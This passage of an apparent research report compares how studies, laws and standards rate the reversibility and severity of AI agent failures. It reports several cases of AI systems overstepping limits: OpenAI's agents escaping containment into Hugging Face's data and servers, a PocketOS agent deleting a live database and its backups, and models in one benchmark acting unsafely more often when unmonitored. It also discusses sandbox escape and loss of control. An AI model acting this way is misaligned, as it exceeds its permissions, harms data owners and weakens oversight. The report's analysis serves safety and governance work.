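In the cases so far, people found out only after the failure what they could restore. Jer Crane spent most of a weekend not knowing whether he would get PocketOS's data back. But a company has to decide what an AI agent may do before the agent does it. A rule against irreversible actions is useful only if the people applying it mostly agree on which actions are irreversible.

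In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) labeled 536 tools in advance by how far someone could undo their effects. A *tool* here is a single operation that an agent can ask other software to carry out, such as reading a file or creating a database table. Waghmare and Sufi want software to use the labels to decide when an agent must ask a person before going ahead.

### Five classes and the test for exact restoration

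| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing | Reading rows from a database | 333 |
| R1, restorable | The actor can put the earlier state back exactly | Saving a new version of some code in Git, a program that keeps the earlier versions | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Creating a database table, which the actor can delete again | 18 |
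| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or an effort with no clear limit | Closing a browser, which may lose unsaved text | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the consequence or make up for it | Sending a confidential file to an outsider | 115 |

An action is R1 only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the actor can restore it without help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. The deletion at PocketOS fails this test because Crane needed Railway to restore the data, so it belongs in R3. Before the recovery, he might reasonably have put it in R4. The access by OpenAI's agents to customer datasets at Hugging Face also fails, because an outsider had reached the data.

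R3 also covers changes to the physical state of things, while deliberately sending content to outsiders is always R4. Taken literally, these definitions make a leaked file less reversible than a robot's mistake, the opposite of the common view. But the study tested only software tools, and its definitions presumably weren't written to cover fatal collisions. Waghmare and Sufi also warn against using reversibility in place of severity.

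### Half of the reviewed labels matched

Of the 203 tools that change something, 115 (57%) are in R4. This doesn't mean that most changes agents make are irreversible, because the list of labels, called the registry, has one entry per tool however often agents use it. Waghmare and Sufi also start from the broadest effect a tool can have, so a tool that can both read and delete gets the class for deleting unless a narrower rule applies. The labels are still drafts, and AI helped to write them.

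Sufi checked 150 of the labels and settled on a rating for 148. There was too little evidence to decide on the other two, both for payment tools.

| Class in the registry | Ratings | Same class | Higher class | Lower class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 | 6 | 0 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 | 20 | 2 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 148 | 75 | 67 | 6 |

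The match rate is 51%, but the sample overrepresents the difficult cases because it included every R1 and R2 tool and only about a tenth of the R0 tools. If each class matched at the same rate as in the sample, about 74% of the 536 labels in the whole registry would match.

Neither figure measures accuracy, because the right answers aren't known. Where Sufi's rating differs from the registry's, either may be wrong. In one case, the AI that assisted the review recommended R0 for a browser search tool, overlooking an option that lets the tool write a file.

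The figures don't measure agreement between independent people either. Sufi, a co-author of the study, approved an AI's suggestions in batches for 139 of the 148 ratings. AI had also helped to draft the labels under review, so the two sets of ratings may share mistakes, which would make the match rate too high. The rate could also be too low if the AI interpreted the rules more strictly than most people would. Waghmare and Sufi originally planned to have three people rate the tools, but this had not happened when the preprint appeared. They are open about this and don't claim that their review replaces those ratings.

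Most of the mismatches were in the three middle classes, where only 17 of 80 ratings matched, compared with 58 of 68 at the two ends of the scale, R0 and R4. Agreement was worst in R1, where 30 of the 31 tools moved to a higher class.

Waghmare and Sufi attribute the differences in ratings partly to assumptions about who can carry out a recovery and whether outsiders have seen the change. For example, an agent might move a meeting in a shared calendar that automatically emails the guests. Such incidental notifications don't count under the study's rules, so the change can still be classed as restorable. A reviewer who agrees on the facts but thinks the emails matter would choose a higher class.

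A simpler scale would resolve some of the disagreement, but not all of it. If tools are sorted only by whether they belong in R4, the match rises to 109 of 148, or 74%. Sufi still rated 35 tools as irreversible that the registry did not.

Another comparison, which needed no reviewer, also found little agreement in the middle classes. Many developers attach hints to their tools about whether a tool only reads, can destroy something or reaches outside a closed system. Waghmare and Sufi used a fixed rule to convert these hints into classes and could compare the results for 481 tools. The labels matched for 353 of 401 tools in R0 and R4, but for only 10 of 80 in the middle classes. Part of this gap comes from the rule, which can't produce R2 because the hints don't cover compensation.

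*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) also uses five levels but divides them differently: two for exact recovery, one for partial compensation and two for irreversible effects. The fourth level therefore means "irreversible" in *POLAR* but "hard to recover" in the other scheme. Kang and colleagues label their tools by hand so that others can inspect the assumptions, but they acknowledge that the labels may still be wrong.

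### Undoing an action after someone else has worked

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether recovery works as the labels assume. In one experiment they saved a copy of a text file, made an edit on the agent's behalf and then changed a different paragraph, as a colleague might. Restoring the saved copy brought back the old text but also erased the colleague's later change in all four versions of the file they tried. Anyone who only compared the restored file with the original would have counted this as a perfect recovery.

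A more careful method, the three-way merge, did better. It compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file to identify who made each edit. In all four versions, it removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. When both edits affected the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

The same thing can happen in a database. Waghmare and Sufi used one of the tools to create a table and then deleted it. An ordinary table left nothing behind, but a table that numbers its rows automatically left an empty internal table, which is why the registry has this tool in R2 and not in R1. If someone had added a row to the new table in the meantime, deleting the table destroyed that row, even though the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted.

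In Git, undoing the agent's action could remove a colleague's work instead. The undo command the study tested steps back from the latest saved version. When a colleague had saved a version after the agent, the command removed the colleague's version from the current history and left the agent's in place, though the colleague's file stayed on the disk. The command also failed to restore everything when someone was halfway through combining two lines of work. The registry labels saving a version in Git as R1, so this label needs a condition.

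Some R4 actions turned out to be recoverable. The tool that changes database rows is in R4 because its changes are final once it finishes. But when Waghmare and Sufi saved the old values first, they could restore them, even after someone had changed a different row.

Recovery can also depend on details that a rater is unlikely to know. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab containing an unsaved draft and then reopened it, Chromium and Firefox restored text from a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three restored a draft from an editor for formatted text. They ran the browsers under different settings, so the browsers themselves may not explain the difference. Still, a single label for "close tab" can't be right in every case.

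These results are hard to reconcile with the view that people can always know in advance whether an action is reversible. *Revisable by Design* (2026) treats the reversibility of a task as a structural property that depends on the agent's tools and is known before the agent starts. That may be true of whether a tool has an undo command, but a colleague can make an edit after the agent starts, which changes what the undo command would destroy.

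Waghmare and Sufi ran small experiments on their own computers, using made-up files and databases, and chose tests to probe particular claims. They made the changes one after another, so they didn't test what happens when two people write at once. Their results show that recovery can fail in these ways, but not how often it does.

### Whether AI models respond to reversibility

If people find these ratings difficult, a company might hope that the agent itself will take more care when an action is hard to undo. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) built a test that could help check this. They treat reversibility as one of six features that affect how risky an action is. The others are how harmful its direct result is, how many people or things it affects, how vulnerable they are, how much else depends on them, and whether anyone can stop the action before it takes effect.

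Shang and colleagues started with 157 records of agents at work in which the risk came from an ordinary task, not an attacker. They cut each record off where the agent had to make a decision, and used AI to write variations that each changed one feature. To make an action less reversible, they could replace a delete command that allows recovery with one that doesn't. They asked 20 models for the next step, and three AI judges decided by majority vote whether that step was safe. The final test has 1,249 items, 112 of which vary reversibility.

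The published analysis doesn't establish whether the models responded to reversibility. In scenarios where the request couldn't be fulfilled safely, the average share of unsafe actions was highest when Shang and colleagues varied oversight (60%) or scale (57%). They chart the results for reversibility but don't discuss them. The share alone can't show whether models responded to a feature, because each feature has its own set of scenarios, and some sets may be harder.

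Comparing each model's behaviour in the same scenario before and after the change would be more informative, but Shang and colleagues do this only for oversight and scale. Of the cases that models had first handled safely, 52% (45 of 86) became unsafe when nobody could check the action, and 18% (14 of 78) became unsafe when the action affected more people or things. Without a similar figure for reversibility, a company shouldn't rely on its agent to be more careful with a permanent deletion than with a recoverable one.

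The project also has a useful procedure for studying human ratings, which would suit the registry's labels. Three people independently judged whether 84 of the models' actions were safe, with the definitions available and without seeing the AI judges' answers. All three gave the same answer for 70 actions. Because they were judging safety, this is only weak evidence of how well they would have agreed on reversibility.

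In early checks, people also found that an edit meant to change one feature sometimes changed another. Assessors may have a similar problem when they have to score severity and reversibility separately, since a frightening outcome can seem more permanent than it is.

### What a framework can ask of assessors

Some published frameworks ask assessors to score reversibility. Assessors will probably recognise most actions that change nothing, but a framework shouldn't assume they will agree on whether someone can undo, compensate for or only partly recover from the effects of other actions.

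Assessors would probably agree more often if the form asked for facts before a score. They could write down what the action changes, where a record of the earlier state exists, who can restore it and for how long, and which outsiders may have seen the change. If two assessors still gave different scores, they could tell whether they disagreed about the facts or about the scoring rules. A trial recovery is better evidence of reversibility than an undo command in a manual, if the trial includes work that other people did after the action.

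The form should also accept "unknown" as an answer. Treating an unknown as irreversible is prudent before an action, and Waghmare and Sufi do this with tools they can't classify. But doing the same in a record of past failures would overstate the permanent losses, as it would have for PocketOS.

Small differences in a framework's scores mean little until at least two people have scored the same cases separately. Of the 73 ratings in the review that didn't match the registry, 42 were off by one class and 31 by more. A score of 3 for one failure and 4 for another is therefore weak evidence that the second is harder to undo.

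## How existing laws and standards treat irreversible harm

An organisation that has to rate AI failures can draw on existing laws and standards rather than invent its own scale. European law, a US military standard, the usual scoring system for software flaws and the safety frameworks of AI companies all address irreversible harm in some way, but they differ in how much weight they give it. Irreversibility can determine whether a rule applies, be one factor among a dozen, or be recorded without affecting the score.

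### The European Union: a factor that nearly always points one way

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. According to an introductory note to the Act (*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*), a system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that already has to meet safety laws, such as a toy, a car or a medical device. It can also be high-risk because it has a listed stand-alone use, such as hiring people or detecting exam fraud.

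Article 7 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission add a use to the Annex III list of high-risk uses if it is at least as risky as those already there. Springlex's *Article 7 Amendments to Annex III* defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, without mentioning reversibility. But the Commission must also consider eleven factors, including how easily people can correct or reverse the outcome with the technical means available. Under the same clause, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as "easily corrigible or reversible".

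This addition replaces a question of fact with a legal presumption. A broken arm counts as not easily reversible even if it heals in two months. A leaked diagnosis probably counts too, because EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right. A company therefore cannot argue that its system is low-risk because the injuries it causes are treatable.

The presumption also limits the factor's usefulness. The Commission can add a use only if it threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, so the presumption nearly always covers the harms under discussion. The factor therefore favours adding almost every candidate and hardly helps to distinguish between them. It also does not apply to most physical-world mistakes. A surgical navigation system like TruDi, for example, would normally be classed as high-risk because it is a medical device, regardless of how reversible its errors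 are.

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines the "serious incidents" that providers of high-risk systems must report. These include deaths and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. They also include serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, whether or not it is permanent. Only a disruption of critical infrastructure has to be both serious and irreversible.

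Read strictly, the condition that a disruption be irreversible excludes almost every outage, because engineers nearly always restore the service. For example, the laboratories hit by the ransomware attack that disrupted blood testing in London, which involved no AI, recovered completely. The disruption would probably not have qualified, although the death it contributed to would have. A looser reading would include every serious outage, because the lost hours cannot be recovered. Neither reading helps a provider much in deciding whether to send a report.

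A provider has two days to report a qualifying infrastructure disruption, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report most other serious incidents. Infrastructure disruptions probably have the shortest deadline because a failing waterworks endangers more people every hour, so an early warning can still prevent harm. The deadlines don't rank incidents by severity, since hardly anyone thinks a disrupted waterworks is worse than a death.

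*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", has since amended the Act to simplify how its rules are implemented. Anyone applying either article should therefore use the amended text.

The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and agents. Its safety chapter covers *systemic risks*, which are risks from the most capable models that could spread widely across the EU. Several characteristics contribute to a risk being systemic, including whether the harm is difficult or impossible to reverse, how quickly it develops and whether it sets off further harms. Irreversibility is not required, so a company can find that a risk is systemic even if the damage is repairable.

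### OpenAI: irreversible or too fast to stop

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company decides which dangerous abilities of its models to track most closely. It currently tracks three: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI improving itself. An ability qualifies only if it creates a risk that meets all five of these criteria:

1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a way in which the ability could cause severe harm.
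2. Measurable: OpenAI can test for the ability.
3. Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. Net new: nobody could have caused the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it is inevitable because nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

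Irreversibility appears only in the fifth criterion, which a harm can meet by being either immediate or impossible to remedy. An attack that blacked out a continent would meet it because the effects would be immediate, even if engineers restored the power within a week. The release of a new pathogen would meet it because people might have no way to stop the deaths that followed, even though most of them would come later. The criterion excludes only harms that are both slow and remediable, such as a gradual rise in fraud that banks can detect and refund. It seems to depend on whether anyone could step in before the severe harm was done, rather than whether anyone could repair it afterwards.

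The framework's discussion of self-improvement supports this reading. OpenAI calls the risk "potentially irremediable" because AI research could accelerate in ways that are hard to track, with unpredictable consequences. It fears falling too far behind for its oversight to work, and doesn't describe any specific permanent damage.

None of the failures described so far comes close to meeting the severity criterion. The Jaguar Land Rover attack cost about £1.9 billion (roughly $2.5 billion). If "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the attack would have had to cost 80 times as much to qualify. A robotaxi that permanently injures a pedestrian meets neither the severity criterion nor the novelty criterion, since human drivers have always injured pedestrians. OpenAI says that it set the bar high on purpose and that its other safety work covers many harms below this level.

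Under OpenAI's framework, a sandbox escape could be serious even if it left no damage to repair, because of what it could lead to. OpenAI warns that a model with strong hacking skills and the ability to work for long periods without direction might get past sandboxes and monitoring. The company could then lose its ability to detect and limit every other risk.

Once OpenAI tracks an ability, it grades models by what they can do and does not formally consider whether the harm could be reversed. A model is rated "High" if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it opens a new one with no ready precedent. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the company's Astra model Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September 2026, because with suitable tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. CNA's *OpenAI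 launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports a second such rating on 5 November.

OpenAI may change these criteria. A month after learning that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), in which it promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards in training as well as deployment. It proposed no new wording for the five criteria, and the posts on its *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November do not include a revised version. A separate document for regulators, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal obligations. The five criteria still matter there because OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for its approach to the most serious risks.

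OpenAI credits Meta's framework with helping to shape OpenAI's five criteria. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have put more weight on the scale of a harm. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, described catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation and gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, identifies capability levels at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Neither definition requires the harm to be irreversible. Both companies have since revised their frameworks, so this comparison may not hold for later versions.

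### The US military: death, lasting damage and $10 million in one category

The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* is a standard for finding and controlling hazards in military equipment. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* dates the current text to 27 September 2023. Engineers first place each possible accident in one of four severity categories. An accident belongs in a category if it meets any one of that category's descriptions.

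| Category | Injury or illness | Environmental damage | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible and significant | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | Reversible and significant | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | At least one lost working day | Reversible and moderate | $100,000 to $1 million |
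| Negligible | No lost working day | Minimal | Less than $100,000 |

Irreversibility counts by itself most clearly in the environmental column, where significant damage from an oil spill is rated one category more severe if it can't be reversed. Permanence also matters in the injury column. A worker whose broken arm heals after six weeks at home has a marginal injury, but one left with a permanently stiff wrist may have a critical one.

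The table's financial column ranks losses by dollar amount, regardless of whether they can be reversed. A factory stoppage that costs $10 million is catastrophic, the same category as a death, even if every machine later runs exactly as before. A worker's permanent partial disability is one category lower. These rankings contradict the claim that severity depends mainly on reversibility, but they reflect only the judgment of the people who wrote the table. That judgment has also changed, as Edition E raised the dollar thresholds. A loss of just over $1 million was catastrophic in the previous edition and is now only critical, although it is no easier to reverse.

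Engineers use the Department of Defense's categories to determine how much attention a hazard needs and how senior an official must be to accept the risk. Putting a death and a $10 million loss in the same category does not mean that the department would trade a life for that sum. But the category alone doesn't show whether an accident was placed in it because it would kill someone or because it would be expensive.

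Engineers then combine the severity category with an estimate of probability. A catastrophic accident that is very unlikely gets the same overall rating, "medium", as a negligible one that will happen frequently. The overall rating therefore doesn't show whether the harm can be reversed.

### Software flaws: recorded but left out of the score

Security teams usually rate software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to help decide which to fix first. The current version, 4.0, appeared in 2023. Its base score depends on how easily an attacker could use the flaw and how much confidentiality, integrity and availability the victim could lose.

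Version 4.0 also has supplemental metrics, which add information without changing the score. One of them, Recovery, records whether a system would recover from an attack automatically, with help from a person or not at all. Another, Safety, records whether an attack could injure someone. Two flaws can therefore have identical scores even if one causes an outage that ends by itself and the other causes an outage that nobody can end.

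This is reasonable because a CVSS score describes a flaw, often before anyone has exploited it, and the same flaw may exist in thousands of organisations. The person who calculates the score can't know which of them have backups.

Each organisation can adjust the score to its own circumstances, but only in some respects. A hospital can raise it if an attack could injure patients, because version 4.0 has a separate safety setting that does affect the score. It can also raise the score for systems it especially needs to keep available. However, no setting raises the score because a backup is missing. A security team that fixes flaws in order of score, as many do, could therefore leave its least recoverable system until last.

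### ARC: how an average hides an irreversible harm

The most recent of these instruments is specific to AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores an agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on twelve dimensions, including reversibility, how much the agent does without supervision, what it has authority to do, how many people a failure could affect and how sensitive its data is. An agent scores 1 for reversibility if its actions are fully reversible, 2 if they are partly reversible and 3 if they are "irreversible or cascading".

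They illustrate the method with typical examples of seven kinds of agent. The physical agent, such as a driverless car or surgical robot, gets a 3 for reversibility. Its average over the twelve dimensions is:

(3 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 1 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 1 + 2 + 1 + 1) / 12 = 23 / 12 ≈ 1.92

If its actions were fully reversible and nothing else changed, the total would be 21 and the average 1.75. Whether a harm is fully reversible or completely irreversible therefore changes the average by only 0.17 points on a scale from 1 to 3.

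| Kind of agent | Score for reversibility | Average of all twelve scores | Risk tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agent | 2 | 2.33 | High |
| Tool-using agent | 2 | 2.08 | High |
| Physical agent | 3 | 1.92 | High |
| Decision support system | 1 | 1.42 | High |
| Transaction agent | 1 | 1.25 | Medium |
| Knowledge assistant | 1 | 1.17 | Medium |
| Code autocomplete tool | 1 | 1.17 | Medium |

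When the agents are ranked by average score, the only one with irreversible actions comes third, behind two whose actions are partly reversible. In a more extreme case, an agent with a 3 for reversibility and a 1 for everything else would have a total of 14 and an average of 1.17, the same as a tool that suggests the next line of code.

Liu and colleagues anticipated this problem. In ARC, a single score of 3 on any dimension puts an agent in the high tier whatever its average, because in their view "no amount of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk property". ARC would therefore rate the agent high-risk and the autocomplete tool medium-risk, even though their averages are the same.

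The average never changes an agent's risk level. Any 3 makes an agent high-risk. Without a 3, any 2 makes it medium-risk. If there are no 2s either, every score is 1, so the average is also 1, below the 1.5 needed for medium risk. Liu and colleagues keep the average because they think it helps to separate low risk from medium, but under their rules the highest score already does this. The average would do harm only if a company used it for something else, such as deciding which of its high-risk agents to inspect first, because the driverless car would then be inspected after the tool-using agent.

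Taking the highest score avoids dilution but hides why a system is high-risk. The decision support system scores 1 for reversibility and is high-risk only because it may handle regulated data, yet it is in the same tier as the physical agent. Reversibility doesn't affect the physical agent's tier either, because three other dimensions also score 3 and full autonomy alone would be enough. A company that sees only "high" can't tell whether it needs a backup, tighter access to its data or an emergency switch.

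Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some people will find the rule too restrictive. They mention software that takes notes during medical consultations, which Britain's National Health Service adopted despite its high-risk features, and say it has made clinical work much more efficient. They answer that spotting a high-risk feature early gives developers time to build protections around it. That is reasonable if the high tier leads to suitable precautions, which in ARC can include outside validation, continuous monitoring and board approval. But four of the seven example agents are already in that tier. If most of a company's agents need the strictest controls, its staff may start to treat those controls as routine paperwork.

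The result also depends heavily on individual scores, which assessors may not agree on. Liu and colleagues give their example transaction agent a 1 for its authority to act, the score for agents that can only read or advise. Yet they describe transaction agents as executing purchases and payments, and their scale gives a 3 for "full transaction execution authority". Changing the 1 to a 3 would move the agent from medium to high. Liu and colleagues say that the scores are illustrative and that scoring is partly subjective.

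### The instruments compared

| Instrument | What people rate with it | Role of irreversibility |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 7 | Uses of AI that might join the high-risk list | One of eleven factors, and the law presumes the answer for harm to health, safety or rights |
| AI Act, Article 3(49) | Incidents that a provider may have to report | A condition, but only for disruption of critical infrastructure |
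| EU Code of Practice | Risks from the most capable general-purpose models | One characteristic that contributes to a risk being systemic |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Abilities of AI models | One of two ways to meet the last of five conditions |
| MIL-STD-882E | Possible accidents with military equipment | Moves significant environmental damage up one category, and permanence counts for injuries but not for money |
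| CVSS 4.0 | Software flaws | Assessors can record it, but it doesn't change the score |
| ARC | AI agents | One of twelve dimensions, though the top score is enough for the high tier |

The scales disagree partly because they rate different things, as the middle column shows. These include a model's abilities, a flaw in a program and an accident that has already happened. Only the accident has a victim whose recovery anyone can check. It would be unfair to criticise CVSS for ignoring a backup that the scorer can't see. But people also use these scales for purposes they weren't designed for, and the scales can give very different answers about the same event.

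### One deletion under three instruments

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to clear out old storage, and the agent deletes the only copy of 40,000 patients' records. The hospital spends months and $3 million rebuilding what it can from paper notes, outside laboratories and family doctors, but some old scans and test results are permanently lost. As far as anyone can tell, no patient is seriously harmed.

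Under OpenAI's framework, the loss of the scans is irremediable, so a risk of this kind could meet the fifth criterion. But it fails the third, because nobody has died and $3 million is less than one sixty-thousandth of $200 billion. A loss this small is not a reason to track an ability under the framework, even though it is permanent for 40,000 people.

The military standard has no column for data, so an engineer would have to rate the deletion by its cost. At $3 million, it is critical, the second-highest category. If restoring a backup had cost $20,000, the deletion would have been negligible, two categories lower. Reversibility makes a large difference here, but only because a recoverable loss is usually cheaper. The missing scans affect the rating only if someone puts a price on them.

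The outcome is least certain under the AI Act. The hospital is working again, so the disruption to its services was not irreversible, even though the loss of the records was. The deletion could still be a serious incident, whether or not it was permanent, if it breached data protection rules, which require organisations to guard personal data against accidental loss as well as theft. However, the duty to report applies to high-risk systems, and a storage clean-up tool probably isn't one. The provider might have nothing to report under the Act, though the hospital could still have duties under data protection law.

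If one of the lost records listed a drug allergy, and a patient died because her doctor couldn't see it, the deletion would become catastrophic under the military standard. Under the AI Act, it would become a serious incident if the agent counts as high-risk, and would have to be reported within ten days. OpenAI's classification would not change, because its threshold is thousands of deaths.

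## Which failure is worse: the arguments set against the cases

One published scale can rate an event near the top while another leaves it out, so the scales don't settle which kind of failure is worst. The cases are better evidence. The table below briefly answers the five questions for each case. Two of the cases, the attacks on Jaguar Land Rover and Synnovis, involved no AI.

| Case | What it harmed | What people restored | Time and cost | How far it could have spread | Later risk |
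|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, San Francisco | A pedestrian, seriously | Unclear | At least four months; cost unknown | Anyone in the path of 950 vehicles | A rare flaw had perhaps gone unnoticed for two years |
| Waymo, Santa Monica | A child, slightly | Probably her full health | No ambulance needed | One child | Investigators had not decided whether the car made a mistake |
| Waymo, school buses | Nobody, as far as Waymo knew | Nothing to restore | Eight weeks to update the fleet | Children at bus stops wherever the cars drove | The update may not have been enough |
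| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Private data, keys and servers | Servers and keys, but not secrecy | Days at Hugging Face, weeks at OpenAI; cost undisclosed | Companies that build on Hugging Face's software | Agents can get past containment and cooperate |
| Espionage campaign of 2025 | A handful of organisations' data | Their control of access, if they found every hidden route | Unknown | About 30 targets | Agents may do most of an intruder's work |
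| PocketOS | A database and its users' bookings | All the data, according to Railway | About two days | PocketOS's customers | One key could delete live data and its backups |
| Jaguar Land Rover | Production and suppliers | Production | Five weeks stopped; about £1.9 billion | Over 5,000 organisations, which it did reach | One firm's stoppage can endanger many others |
| TruDi surgery | At least ten patients, allegedly | Some injuries, but probably not the strokes | Over a year for one patient | Every patient treated with the same software | Nobody has established the cause |
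| Synnovis | Patients, appointments and private data | All the laboratory services | About five months | Other hospitals and the national blood supply | Lost computer access can kill |

### What the cases have in common

Whether a failure was physical or digital is a poor guide to how much people could restore. The girl in Santa Monica probably healed without treatment, while one TruDi patient was still struggling to walk more than a year after her operation. PocketOS got its database back, but Hugging Face can't make its copied data secret again.

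The victim's resources mattered in several cases. Hindustan Times' *Why the OpenAI escape is the most worrying AI mishap yet* points out that a weaker victim might have fared much worse than Hugging Face, which was worth $4.5 billion and had hundreds of employees and its own security team. PocketOS was much smaller and recovered only because its hosting company had copies that PocketOS didn't know about.

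The largest difference is how far the harm could spread. One car usually hits one person, whereas the attack on Jaguar Land Rover affected thousands of firms. But a physical failure can also spread widely when many machines share the same software, as Waymo's cars did.

These nine cases can't show how often such failures happen. Most of them became public because they were unusual, costly or legally reportable, and a company that restores a deleted database has little reason to announce the deletion.

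### Physical mistakes first

Two groups that started work on robot safety in 2026 argue that the field neglects physical AI. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching the research laboratory Convergent Robotics, think the most dangerous property of physical AI is that it acts directly on the world, which often makes the consequences irreversible. They expect robots to be much harder to roll back, sandbox or switch off than programs.

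Before an agent changes a company's database, engineers can test the change on an exact copy. They can also make the agent wait for approval, log every step and restore a saved version if something goes wrong. For a robot, each of these precautions is only approximate. A simulated kitchen may get the floor's friction wrong or leave out a toddler. The robot's log records what its sensors detected, which may differ from what was there. Nobody can pause a falling box while they decide what to do, and even stopping the robot may be dangerous, since a drone that cuts its motors falls.

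The Cruise crash supports almost all of this. The software located the woman incorrectly, and the car moved off before a person could intervene.

*Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, 2026) argues that robots need several layers of safeguards that take their surroundings into account, because people can trick them into unsafe actions. Penn Engineering, where some of the researchers work, explains that robots can turn flawed reasoning into physical action, and SpaceWar reports that the paper concerns systems that can affect their environment irreversibly. This is a good argument for giving robots their own safeguards, but it doesn't show that a robot's mistake is worse than a stolen database.

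The cases weaken the other half of the argument, that people can usually undo a digital action. PocketOS's agent deleted the live database even though it was working in a staging environment, where developers rehearse changes. Hugging Face's staff used logs to reconstruct thousands of the intruders' actions, but this didn't retrieve any of the copied data. Synnovis rebuilt its laboratory systems, but a patient had died. Rolling back a system repairs only that system, and the worst digital harms, other people's possession of the data and the patient's death, were outside it.

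The Santa Monica case poses the opposite problem for the argument, because it was a physical collision with a child that probably left no lasting injury.

Someone who puts physical mistakes first could reply that the hospital deaths seem graver than the lost appointments because they are bodily harm. That is persuasive, but it is a reason to put bodily harm first, whatever caused it. Hospital ransomware would then rank near the top of the list, well above a robot arm that crushes a crate.

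They could also reply that today's cases understate the danger. The Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* argues that an AI system without a body usually has to persuade a person to act for it. A lawsuit alleges that Google's Gemini told a man to stage a "catastrophic accident" at a storage unit at Miami International Airport. He waited for a truck, gave up and went home, but a sufficiently capable robot could have acted without him.

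The institute accepts that AI systems can currently get a person to do something more easily than they can control a robot. It reports that the general-purpose models now driving robots typically succeed at about 80 to 90% of tasks in controlled tests, which is not good enough for most homes. Its argument is therefore a prediction, and none of the nine cases tests it. The institute also has an interest in the argument, because it is asking for donations to a field it calls neglected, though it could still be right.

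Alt and colleagues also worry about an effect that has little to do with accidents. When machines do most of the work in a port or warehouse, companies redesign the place around them, and people forget how to run it themselves. Alt and colleagues compare this to cities, where planners are now struggling to reverse decades of development around the car. This might be the hardest of all these effects to reverse, but it would happen gradually and with everyone's consent, or at least without anyone stopping it, and the cases provide no evidence about it.

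### Loss of containment first

Other people would rank a sandbox escape as the worst failure even if it did no damage, because of what it makes possible. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* gives the hypothetical example of General Motors letting its employees race modified trucks in an enclosed arena, where the damage from any crash would stay inside. AI tests aren't always contained in this way. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compares the Hugging Face break-in to a new aeroplane falling on people who weren't passengers.

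If an agent stays in its sandbox, the developer knows roughly the worst it can do. Once it gets out, the harm it can do depends on what it finds and how soon someone stops it. Losing the ability to stop an agent would therefore make every other failure harder to limit.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, try to make this concern measurable. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, and could estimate the economic cost of 12. They rate each of the 12 on two axes. *Severity* is how many people the event affects and how badly. *Persistence* is how hard it is to interrupt, which includes both keeping the AI from doing more harm and halting the damage it has already set going. The result is three degrees of lost control:

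- A *deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain.
- A *bounded* loss of control can do great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain.
- A *strict* loss of control is as severe and permanent as an event can be, such as human extinction.

Persistence differs from irreversibility. Stix and colleagues compare it to a row of falling dominoes and ask how hard it is to stop the row from falling, not whether anyone can stand the fallen ones up again. A fatal collision that ends in two seconds has almost no persistence, although nobody can undo it.

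They use cost to place the scenarios on a scale from 0 to 100:

Score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The second logarithm sets the top of the scale at $550 trillion, their figure for human extinction. Every tenfold rise in cost adds about 6.8 points. Deviations end at a score of 62, or $1.4 billion, a limit they adapted from a US Department of Homeland Security threshold for national-level events. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios costs $30 billion and scores 71, so all 12 score higher than any case in the table.

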